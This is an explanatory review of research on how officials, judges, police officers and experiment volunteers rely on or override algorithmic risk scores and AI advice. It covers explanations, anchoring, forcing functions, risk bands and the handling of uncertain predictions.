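The study offers some evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant facts outside the model and reacted less to dramatic events. According to Albright, the study found that judges in general became harsher after a local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, even though that arrest had no bearing on the person now in front of them.

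### Does this mean judges should have less discretion?

If nine in ten judges make worse decisions when they override, a court could apparently improve its decisions by forbidding overrides. Research by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Albright cites, seems to support this. They estimate that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42 per cent without increasing crime.

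The Dane County results favour the opposite conclusion, but the two sets of findings may be compatible. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a rule that released the same share of people, so they tested how well the tool ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a recommendation with a cutoff already set, which would have imposed cash bail on 36 per cent of defendants, compared with the 25 per cent on whom judges imposed it. A score can rank people better than a judge does and still come with a recommendation that is too harsh. A court that removed discretion would have to accept the cutoff as well as the ranking. In Kentucky, a binding cutoff at 14 points would have given lenient bail to about 90 per cent of defendants, and one at 4 points to far fewer.

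Some overrides that look like errors may serve legitimate aims that the researchers did not measure. Missing a court date and attacking a witness both count as misconduct, but a judge has good reason to worry more about the second. She may also consider that a defendant will lose his job if he stays in jail. Angelova and colleagues' method assumes that the judges' objectives are well specified, which is more reasonable for bail, where the law names two outcomes to prevent, than for child protection, where an investigation can help or harm a family in many ways.

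The estimates for detained defendants are also uncertain. In the example above, the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained may differ from the 20 whom only the stricter judge detained. If the lenient judge knew something alarming about those ten, the true number of failures would be higher than the number projected from the trend, and some overrides towards detention would be better than they seem.

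Even if these problems are small, a ban on overrides would also stop good judges from correcting the tool's mistakes. A court could try to identify these judges and give them more freedom, but this takes a lot of data. If a good judge's overrides are right 60 per cent of the time, a court would need to know the outcomes of about 100 of them to distinguish her with reasonable confidence from a judge who is right half the time. When she overrides the tool to detain someone, the court never learns what that person would have done if released.

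It may be more practical to ask judges for better reasons when they override a recommendation. The successful judges apparently had information that was not in the model, and a court could require judges to state such information for each override. Kentucky accepted "flight risk" as a reason, although failure to return to court was one of the outcomes its score already predicted.

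## Experiments with officials: explanations, and advice that confirms what the officer thinks

Designers hope that explaining a tool's output will help officers see when to follow it. Call screeners in Allegheny County wanted to know what the score was based on, and some laws give the people affected a right to an explanation. In experiments, however, explanations often make people readier to accept a tool's output whether it is right or wrong. In one experiment, Dutch police officers' trust depended more clearly on whether the advice matched their own judgement than on whether it was explained.

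### Five kinds of explanation

"Explanation" can mean several things. The table shows how each might read for an invented family that a child-protection tool scored 17 out of 20.

| Kind | What the screener might read | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted factors | "Earlier reports +5, mother's age +2, steady address −1" | Compare the factors with the file, though not the weights |
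| Rule | "Three or more reports in a year and a child under five: high" | Check whether the family meets each condition |
| Similar past cases | "Courts removed a child in 19 of the 50 most similar families" | Ask whether those families really resemble this one, if she can see their files |
| What would change the result | "With one report instead of three, the score would be 12" | Check the decisive fact first |
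| General account of the model | "Uses county records. Does not use the caller's allegation" | Recognise facts outside the model |

The first four are local explanations, which concern a single result, and the last is a global one, which describes how the system works in general. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, consider local explanations better suited to frontline work because officers decide case by case. But the Douglas County caseworkers who blamed a score on criminal records that the model did not use needed a global explanation, because a list of the top factors for one family would not necessarily have shown them what the model left out.

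### Dutch police officers and the escape routes

In May and June 2021, Selten and colleagues asked Dutch police officers to respond to three invented crimes: a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each case the officer had to help seal off the area by choosing one of two locations on a map. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended a location.

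The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location would seem right to them. Officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape in fast cars by motorway, so a position near the motorway matched their professional judgement and the alternative did not. For each crime, the researchers randomly varied which location the system recommended and whether a short explanation came with it. Of the roughly 400 officers who received the survey, 124 completed at least one scenario, giving 294 responses in total. They rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

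| Average trust in the advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice went against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched what they thought, by about 0.4 points (p = 0.003). Explanations raised trust by only about 0.13 points, which is not statistically significant, although officers noticed that the explained advice was more detailed. The sample was too small to show that explanations have no effect, because the margin of error includes a gain of 0.4 points, as large as the estimated effect of matching advice. Selten and colleagues accept that a larger study might find a small effect but doubt that it would matter much in practice.

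Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it (p = 0.045). On the published estimates, an officer with a trust rating of 4 would follow the advice about 52 per cent of the time, and one with a rating of 6 about 63 per cent. The paper does not directly test whether explanations, or a match with the officer's judgement, changed what officers chose. If a match affected their choices only through the extra 0.4 points of trust, they would follow the advice about two percentage points more often.

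An agreement rate does not measure how much the advice influenced officers, because some might have chosen the recommended location anyway. A fifth group chose a location without advice, which could have shown how many officers would pick the recommended one unprompted, but the researchers dropped this group because it was not relevant to their registered hypotheses.

### Is it a bias to trust advice that agrees with you?

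Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, which Snow also saw in her interviews. But an officer without this bias could also have good reason to trust matching advice much more. Suppose an officer choosing between two locations is right 70 per cent of the time, the tool is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 56 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 6 per cent, so when they agree, the shared answer is right about 90 per cent of the time (56 ÷ 62). The tool alone is right in 24 per cent of cases and the officer alone in 14 per cent, so when they disagree, the tool is right only about 63 per cent of the time (24 ÷ 38).

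She would also follow the tool when they disagreed, since 63 per cent is still better than even. Refusing would be a sign of bias, but the experiment could not detect it because neither location was correct. Officers also rated advice that went against their judgement close to 5 out of 7 on average, so the paper's claim that they trust only advice confirming what they already thought is too strong.

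If officers resist advice that contradicts them, they will stop some of a tool's errors, but they will also resist a tool that corrects a mistake most of them share. An agency that buys a tool to counter officers' prejudices may find that they ignore it when it contradicts those prejudices.

### A teacher with a score of 4

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three studies testing whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and whether they are more likely to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school that had to let one of three new teachers go. Those in the first two studies were ordinary citizens, who can serve on such boards in the Netherlands, and those in the third were civil servants.

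Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for how well she was likely to perform. Half read that the score came from a machine-learning algorithm and half that it came from consultants, and both groups read that it was 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants who dismissed her were following the score over the evaluation.

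| Study | Participants | Followed the "algorithm" | Followed the "consultants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two studies, it made no significant difference whether people thought the score came from a computer. The civil servants followed advice attributed to an algorithm significantly less often than advice attributed to consultants (p = 0.006). In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

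These results are evidence against a special deference to computers, but they are less informative about automation bias as the aviation studies measured it. The NASA students had to track a moving target while deciding whether to check a gauge. The school-board participants had only one decision to make, and the evidence against the score was beside it in the same table. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference may grow once officials have worked for years with tools that are usually right. It is also unclear whether overriding the score was the better choice. If participants believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy, dismissing a different teacher could mean they relied on the score too little.

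### The same score with a Moroccan name

The second study also tested selective adherence. For about half of the participants, the teacher with a score of 4 had a typical Dutch surname. For the others, she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan background. The analysis covered the 792 participants of Dutch descent. They dismissed the low-scoring teacher in 12.3 per cent of cases when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one.

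This result is weaker than its status suggests. It has become a standard reference for the idea that officials follow an algorithm when it agrees with their prejudices, but the gap amounts to about 14 people. The gap is significant at the usual level only in the one-sided test that the researchers had registered (p = 0.042, against 0.083 for the ordinary two-sided test), and it is no longer significant when participants who misread the task are excluded. Most of it comes from people who thought that consultants had produced the score, as the figures for the two kinds of advice show.

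| Dismissed the low-scoring teacher | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an "algorithm" | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Score from "consultants" | 6.2% | 12.9% |

The difference between the two rows could be due to chance (p = 0.147), so the study does not establish that algorithms reduce the problem. It also does not support the researchers' further hypothesis that a seemingly neutral algorithm would make people feel freer to act on prejudice.

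The design also doesn't show whether the Moroccan name made participants more likely to believe a low score or more likely to dismiss the teacher whatever her score. Only the teacher with the lowest score ever had that name, so participants who reacted in either way would have added equally to the gap. To tell the two reactions apart, the researchers would have needed a version in which she had a good score, or one in which nobody had a score.

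Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review two studies of American criminal justice that support the general idea. In Kentucky, Stevenson found that judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. In experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white one. Neither study compared the score with equivalent human advice, but the Kentucky evidence comes from real decisions.

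### Civil servants after the benefits scandal

The civil servants in the third study did the opposite of what the theory predicts. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0 per cent dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent when she had a Dutch one (p = 0.020).

The survey went out weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to select childcare benefit applications that seemed risky. Officials then checked these by hand. They wrongly accused families, many with a second nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments that reached tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

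Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations for the reversal:

- Civil servants may have the training to set prejudice aside. The researchers doubt this, because other studies have found discrimination among highly educated professionals.
- Participants may have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially since the survey came through a panel with links to the government.
- The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination. The researchers find this the most plausible.

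The researchers' evidence for the third explanation is that a third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of government algorithms. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the "algorithm" about as often as the "consultants" (6.9 against 8.8 per cent, p = 0.431). This helps to explain why the others distrusted the algorithm, but not why civil servants spared the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, since they also did so when they believed that consultants had written the score. A wish to look unprejudiced would explain that equally well. Because nobody ran the study with civil servants before the scandal, the scandal's effect cannot be separated from the difference between officials and citizens. Even if the researchers are right, they could not tell how long the effect would last.

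Both Dutch experiments used invented systems, so later progress in AI has not made their results obsolete, as it has the results of tests on real models. But officials have become more familiar with AI. In 2020, only about one in five of the citizens given the "algorithm" said they knew that public bodies used such systems. Repeating the third study today would show whether officials remained cautious after the news coverage faded.

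### Why explanations make bad advice more convincing

None of the Dutch school-board studies included an explanation of the score, and the police experiment had no wrong answers. The evidence on whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad therefore has to come from experiments with online volunteers.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations helped, the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone judged 51 per cent correctly, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. When the AI is more accurate than people, an explanation can improve results simply by making them agree with it more often.

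Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people accept 70 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. They therefore accept 56 right answers and reject 10 wrong ones, which makes 66 correct decisions. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, the total becomes 64 + 8 = 72. The explanations appear to have worked, but people have become no better at spotting errors. With a tool that is right in only 50 of 100 cases, the same change leaves the total at 60.

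Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which the AI and people were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the words that had counted most, or a written argument for the answer. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve the results further. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

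One reason is that an explanation usually gives evidence for only one answer. If a beer review opens with praise and ends in disgust, and the tool highlights only the praise, a reader may stop after the first sentence. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both answers made people somewhat less likely to accept wrong advice, but this version did less well overall. In the main study, a variant that showed evidence for the second answer only when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve results.

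People can also trust a recommendation more simply because it comes with an explanation. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of police recommendations on members of the public and found that any form of explanation increased trust. They suggest that citizens may respond to the effort the government makes, whatever the explanation says. That may be welcome when a citizen decides whether to use a police website, but an officer who reacted the same way would trust a faulty score more because someone had made the effort to explain it.

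### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

One set of experiments did find that explanations reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely consequences of a mistake, rather than deferring out of habit alone. They also argue that most earlier explanations took about as much effort to check as doing the task.

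The 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the error. The highlighted route reduced over-reliance (accepting the AI's wrong answers) in large mazes, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Replacing it with written directions ("left, up, right") removed the benefit, because following them was hard work.

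A simple model shows why. Suppose a participant loses 10 units for a mistake and the AI is wrong one time in five, so a participant who accepts its answer unchecked loses 2 units on average. Let *t* be the effort of solving the maze alone and *k* the effort of checking the explanation, and assume that either one reveals any error.

- In a small maze, *t* is 1. She solves it herself with or without an explanation, which therefore changes nothing.
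- In a large maze, *t* is 7. Without an explanation she accepts the answer, because 2 is less than 7. With a highlighted route, *k* is 1, so she checks it and catches the errors.
- In a large maze with written directions, *k* is 5. Checking is easier than solving the maze, but it still costs more than accepting the answer, so she accepts it.

More generally, if *e* is the AI's error rate and *L* the loss from a mistake, an explanation reduces over-reliance when *k* < *eL* < *t*. Checking the explanation (*k*) must take less effort than doing the task (*t*), and little enough to be worth it given the expected loss from accepting the AI's answer unchecked (*eL*). Raising *L* should also help, and participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

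For an officer, *t* is the effort of reading the whole file and calling the school, and *L* depends on how much a mistake matters to her. An overworked caseworker has the most to gain from a good explanation, because she has no time for the full task. But if the explanation takes ten minutes to verify, she will probably skip it. In the model, officers also check a very accurate tool less, because a lower *e* makes accepting its advice less risky.

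It is uncertain how far the result extends to officials. The participants were paid volunteers playing a game that some of them enjoyed. The finding that over-reliance fell to zero when the tool coloured the route blue beyond the wall is based on 15 people. A continuous path through a maze also proves which exit is correct, whereas no explanation can prove a forecast about a family. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that common methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each factor contributed to a result, do not necessarily show whether the result is true.

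### One explanation to check and one to believe

The police experiment included some explanations that officers could check and some that they could not. In the burglary scenario, two offenders had fled north on a scooter with a German number plate. The explanation for one location was that it lay on the quickest route to Germany, which an officer can confirm from a map. The explanation for the other was that burglary suspects often flee by quiet roads. An officer may agree with this from experience, but she has nothing in front of her that could disprove it. Selten and colleagues did not compare explanations by how easily officers could check them, so the two kinds may have had different effects that the overall result does not show.

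The same contrast is possible for the invented family with a score of 17. Suppose the screener reads this: "Main factors: three reports in the past year (3 February, 11 May, 12 May) and an adult in the home with an assault conviction (D. Kerr, 2022). With one report, the score would be 12." She opens the file and finds that the two May reports came from a teacher and a nurse who had seen the same bruise. The caller has also just told her that Kerr moved out in the summer. In about three minutes, she has learned that the model counted one incident twice and included the conviction of a man who no longer lives there. She has good reason to treat 17 as too high and can record it for her supervisor.

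Now suppose she reads instead: "The model identified a pattern of family instability typical of high-risk households." Nothing in the file could contradict this, because it doesn't refer to any particular fact. Most families reported to a hotline have had some kind of upheaval. If she was already worried about the family, the sentence will seem to confirm her worry, and if she wasn't, she can dismiss it as vague. An explanation like this leaves the most room for selective adherence, because the reader supplies the evidence herself.

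The dated list, too, might leave the officer more confident than she should be. If all the reports were separate and Kerr still lived there, she would know that the model had used the right facts, but not that it had weighed them well or that the forecast was sound. The list also draws her attention to what the model used. If the caller has described a new injury, she needs to know that the model left it out, so a designer should add a line from the general account of the model, such as "today's allegation is not included".

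Two of the three researchers behind the police experiment have since moved away from the hope that explanations work by themselves. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) propose a model of how explanations, the officer, the task and the organisation together produce appropriate reliance. They argue that an explanation should ideally give an officer reasons to follow, reject or cross-check the advice. The dated list could support any of these, depending on what the screener finds in the file, whereas the sentence about instability gives her only a reason to follow the score.

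## Experiments on the interface: when advice appears, how it is shown and what makes the user stop and think

Besides explaining a score, designers have to decide when it appears, what form it takes, whether the officer must do something before acting on it, and whether to show it when the prediction is uncertain. Most experiments on these choices used paid online participants, and only a few used professionals.

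### Before or after the officer's own judgement

One critic suspects anchoring in VioGén. Anchoring can keep an officer too close to the tool's estimate or to her own, depending on which comes first. Suppose a caseworker would put a family's risk at 20 per cent from the file alone, and the tool's estimate is 60 per cent. If she sees the tool's estimate first, she might settle on 40. If she has to record her own first, she might move only to 25. Recording her own view first therefore protects her from the tool's errors, but also makes her less likely to correct her own.

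The tool's influence on her is (*p* − *b*)/(*r* − *b*), where *b* is her estimate without the tool, *r* is the tool's estimate and *p* is her final answer. It is 0 if she ignores the tool and 1 if she adopts its estimate. In the example it is 0.5 when she sees the score first and 0.125 when she sees it last.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen used this measure to compare six versions of a screen. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one setting, 1,156 people estimated how likely real American defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and in the other, 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default.

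| Version | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The person's profile only |
| Prediction | The profile and the tool's estimate |
| Default | The same, with the tool's estimate already filled in as the answer |
| Update | The profile, then, after a first answer, the tool's estimate and a chance to revise |
| Explanation | The tool's estimate and the factors that raised or lowered it |
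| Feedback | The tool's estimate and, after each answer, what had really happened |

Each participant judged 40 cases, giving forecasts in steps of ten percentage points. A forecast earned 1 minus its squared error, so a forecast of 30 per cent for a defendant who then missed court earned 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Every version with the tool beat the baseline except Feedback, and Update did best in both settings. But no version led people to rely on the tool more when it was more accurate, and participants could not judge the tool's accuracy or their own.

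The failure of Feedback should temper hopes that Allegheny's screeners would make better overrides simply by learning what happened to each family. If a tool gives a defendant a 40 per cent chance of violating his release and he does not violate it, the forecast may still have been sound, but someone who sees one case at a time can easily mistake it for an error.

Answering first improved accuracy only modestly, and the participants were not good forecasters. In the pretrial setting, their accuracy averaged 0.768 across all versions, against 0.803 for the tool. About 32 per cent of the defendants in the sample violated their release, so a person who answered "30 per cent" every time would have averaged about 0.78, higher than the average participant.

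Researchers disagree about what a second online experiment shows. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) had 531 people predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be arrested again, and found no clear difference between seeing the tool's prediction before making their own and seeing it afterwards. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data by comparing participants with an ideally rational user of the same information. They concluded that people came closer to relying on the tool appropriately when they made their own prediction first.

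### What radiologists did with a late second opinion

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if professionals see advice before or after making their own judgement. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw an AI tool's output from the start. The other eight made their own diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise. When the tool flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the second group 65 per cent (p = 0.07).

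The eight who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the tool, even though the tool was more accurate than they were (94 per cent against 90). They were also less inclined than the first group to ask a colleague when they reported something the tool had not flagged. They resembled the Douglas County teams, who consulted the score last and then mostly looked for reasons it was wrong.

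Seeing the tool's output first helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings that experts seldom dispute, the group that saw it first was right 96 per cent of the time when the tool was right, against 94 per cent in the other group. When the tool was wrong, the group that saw it first was right 62 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent. If these small and uncertain differences are real, showing the output first raises accuracy by two percentage points when the tool is right and lowers it by four when the tool is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the tool is right more than two-thirds of the time. This tool was right well over two-thirds of the time, but an agency whose tool errs more often, or errs mainly in the gravest cases, could reach the opposite conclusion.

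Asking for a first answer added little or no time, as both groups spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray. The main problem with the extra step was that it changed so little. The radiologists had already reached a conclusion when the advice arrived, and using it meant reopening the case.

An agency could avoid this by not asking the officer to revise anything. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the human and computer judgements independently and combining them afterwards. In a simple version, a second officer who has not seen the score decides whenever the first officer and the tool disagree. In the escape-route example, the officer and the tool were both right in 56 per cent of cases and disagreed in 38 per cent. A second officer who is also right 70 per cent of the time would correctly settle 26.6 of those 38 percentage points, for a total of 82.6 per cent, slightly better than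 the tool's 80 per cent. The gain depends on the two officers and the tool making unrelated mistakes, and the agency has to pay a second officer in more than a third of cases.

### Making people stop and think

Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt snap judgements. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, built three of them into a decision aid. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The voluntary tool in the larger Colorado county somewhat resembled the third design, since staff had to choose to open it.

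The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with short explanations, and named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
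| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient and substitute both right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The experiment tested three forcing functions, which made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or click to see it. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, these designs cut over-reliance on that suggestion by a quarter and more than tripled the share of people who found the right one. People without any AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show which one an agency should choose for its officers.

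The forcing functions also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. If people caught more of the AI's errors without doing better overall, they must have rejected more of its good suggestions. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time without a forcing function and 67 per cent with one. An agency that fears one kind of error far more than the other might accept that trade-off, but it should not expect a forcing function to make officers better at telling good advice from bad.

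Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues rated the forcing functions as more complex than the other kind of design, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system again were not significant. These average differences are smaller than the researchers suggest when they stress that people disliked the designs that helped them most. However, people who trusted and liked their version of the system more did tend to perform worse when the AI was wrong.

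The researchers also used a questionnaire on how much people enjoy mental effort to check who benefited. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share who got both ingredient and substitute right from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy mental effort, and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier task of finding the ingredient, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent respectively. The difference in benefit therefore seems to arise where extra thought takes the most work, as it would in a long and contradictory case file.

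With 80 screening decisions a day, a 30-second pause before each would add only 40 minutes of staff time a day across Allegheny's whole office. But a screener with other calls waiting may spend the pause on the next case. Requiring a provisional decision before she sees the score at least leaves a record of her judgement, which a supervisor can compare with the final decision.

### Numbers, bands and colours

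Many agencies convert a probability into one of a few levels. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, a tool West Yorkshire Police use to grade the likelihood of reoffending as low, medium or high. Levels are easy to remember and to link to procedures, but they distort the differences in risk between cases.

If an agency labels a risk below 20 per cent low, 20 to just under 40 per cent medium, and 40 per cent or more high, families at 39 and 41 per cent get different labels, while families at 41 and 85 per cent get the same one. If the screen instead shows the risk rounded to the nearest 10 per cent, as Green and Chen's did, the displayed figure is never more than five points from the model's estimate.

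Labels near a cut-off are also unstable. Suppose retraining the model on slightly different data shifts each estimate at random, with a standard deviation of three points. A family at 39 per cent then has about a 37 per cent chance of moving into the high band, although nothing about the family has changed. For a family at 30 per cent, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

Such levels can change when a model learns from different data. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict which applicants an American university would admit. One learned from one year of past applications and the other from two, but they were otherwise identical. The models were about equally accurate, yet when they sorted 19,545 applicants into ten levels, they assigned different levels to 73.2 per cent of them.

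The radiologists' experiment shows how marking a threshold can affect a professional's decision. The AI tool displayed a confidence figure for every finding and added a red triangle when confidence reached 60 per cent. Radiologists who saw this output before diagnosing reported 20 per cent of findings with a confidence of 55 to 59 per cent, and 48 per cent of those between 60 and 65. Among radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the output, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. Most of this second group's 15-point rise probably reflects differences in the X-rays themselves, because they made nearly all their diagnoses before any triangle appeared. Subtracting that rise from the first group's 28 points leaves about 13 points that the triangle seems to have added.

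All these radiologists could see the exact figure next to the triangle, so printing a probability beside a coloured band may not be enough to counteract the colour. The apparent jump between orange and red in the western American county is consistent with this. A designer who wants officers to treat 59 and 61 per cent alike would do better to leave out the line between them.

Admissions officers, by contrast, responded little to the level they saw. Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of two models supplied the level shown for each applicant. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher level raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21). The university attached no action to any level, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters that could outweigh the level shown.

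Because only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, the margin of error around this result still allows for a relative increase of about a quarter. The officers may also have ignored the levels. Lee and colleagues regard the scores as meaningful inputs because applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but that would also happen if the officers favoured the same applicants without using the scores. The experiment shows that an arbitrary difference between models had little effect on decisions, but it leaves open whether the scores helped the officers.

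The word "risk" may change how people act on a number. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk on Green and Chen's research, reports that participants who saw risk scores became more averse to risk. If officers respond the same way, two of them could agree that a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing court, but the one who had seen a score might be more likely to detain him.

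### When the model is unsure

A tool could help officers most by flagging which of its outputs they should doubt, because people are poor at spotting these on their own. Lee and colleagues cite work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate.

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling uncertain predictions. Selective abstention withholds them, so the officer decides alone, while selective friction shows them with a yellow flag. For both, the paper measures uncertainty with Shannon entropy. For a predicted probability *p* this is *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is one half. An agency that sets the entropy limit at 0.9 would withhold or flag every prediction between about 32 and 68 per cent.

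In child protection, such a rule with an entropy limit of 0.9 would hide the score for the families at greatest risk and show it for most of the rest. In the larger Colorado county, the highest score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance of removal, which gives an entropy of almost 1. A score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance, which gives an entropy of 0.58. Entropy suits yes-or-no predictions where both answers are common, but when the event is rare, the cases nearest to 50 per cent are those at highest risk.

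Entropy also does not distinguish between two kinds of doubt. A forecast of 48 per cent may rest on thousands of similar families, about half of whom had a child removed, or on a handful of unusual ones. The entropy is the same in both cases, but the forecast is unreliable only in the second. Officers would learn more from a message such as "few similar families in the data" than from a general warning.

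Uncertain predictions may also be more common for minorities, because a model usually has less data on them. Suppose 800 applicants belong to a majority and 200 to a minority, and the model's predictions are uncertain for 10 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. If the tool abstains in these cases, officers decide 80 majority and 60 minority cases without it. The minority makes up 20 per cent of all applicants but 43 per cent of those who go through this slower and less consistent process.

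Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction, mainly because everyone then goes through the same process and the officer keeps the prediction. They find it easier to defend under British equality law, but admit that it may not improve decisions. They worry most about a case where the model makes a favourable but uncertain prediction and the officer overrides it. The yellow flag is meant to make her look more closely, but it also gives her a respectable reason to act on a prejudice.

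Their argument is legal and uses hypothetical cases from lending and sentencing. They rely on a study by Angelova and colleagues for evidence that most overrides are no better than random, but they describe it as research on lenders when its subjects were bail judges. Buçinca and colleagues tested something close to selective friction, a screen that showed the AI's confidence only when that confidence was low. They found no significant difference between this version and the ordinary explanation. A warning will also have less effect if officers see it on every third case.

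*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tests another rule for withholding advice. Volunteers made their own prediction about a defendant, and the system then showed the tool's estimate only if it predicted that the estimate would be more accurate than theirs. This addresses a weakness of abstention, which assumes that a person will do better whenever the model is unsure. A case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the person. But the system needs a record of outcomes to learn who is likely to be right, and an agency often has none for families whom no investigator visited.

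### From online volunteers to officers with caseloads

The volunteers in these experiments lacked the main thing that officers can add, which is relevant information the model does not have. Green and Chen's pretrial profiles contained the five facts that the model used, plus race and gender, which the researchers had left out of the model, as developers usually do. Participants therefore had no legitimate extra information and could improve on the tool only by weighing the same five facts better. A hotline screener, by contrast, also has the caller's account. The experiments cannot show how well people use relevant information that only they have.

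The computer was also better at these tasks than the people, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that combining the two helps less often when that is the case. In the meal experiment, people working alone found the right ingredient 42 per cent of the time, the AI alone 75 per cent, and the two together 56 or 57 per cent. One would expect the combination to do worse than the AI alone there, and the result doesn't show that caseworkers would do worse than a model that isn't given the allegation.

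Some volunteers may hardly have tried. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of 260 recruits for picking an ingredient that was not on the plate in more than half of the questions. Volunteers also had little at stake, since even a perfect forecast earned them at most five extra cents in Green and Chen's study. Officers face real consequences, which could make them more careful about a score or, as with ICE officers, more reluctant to contradict it.

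The radiologists' results hint that anchoring depends on the stakes. When the tool flagged a minor finding, radiologists who saw its output first reported the finding 76 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who diagnosed first. For findings that needed urgent care, the order made almost no difference (67 and 65 per cent). The evidence for a general rule is weak because the researchers planned this comparison only after seeing their results, and the 19 participants knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers. If the pattern holds, officers will be most prone to anchoring in routine cases, which make up most of a caseload.

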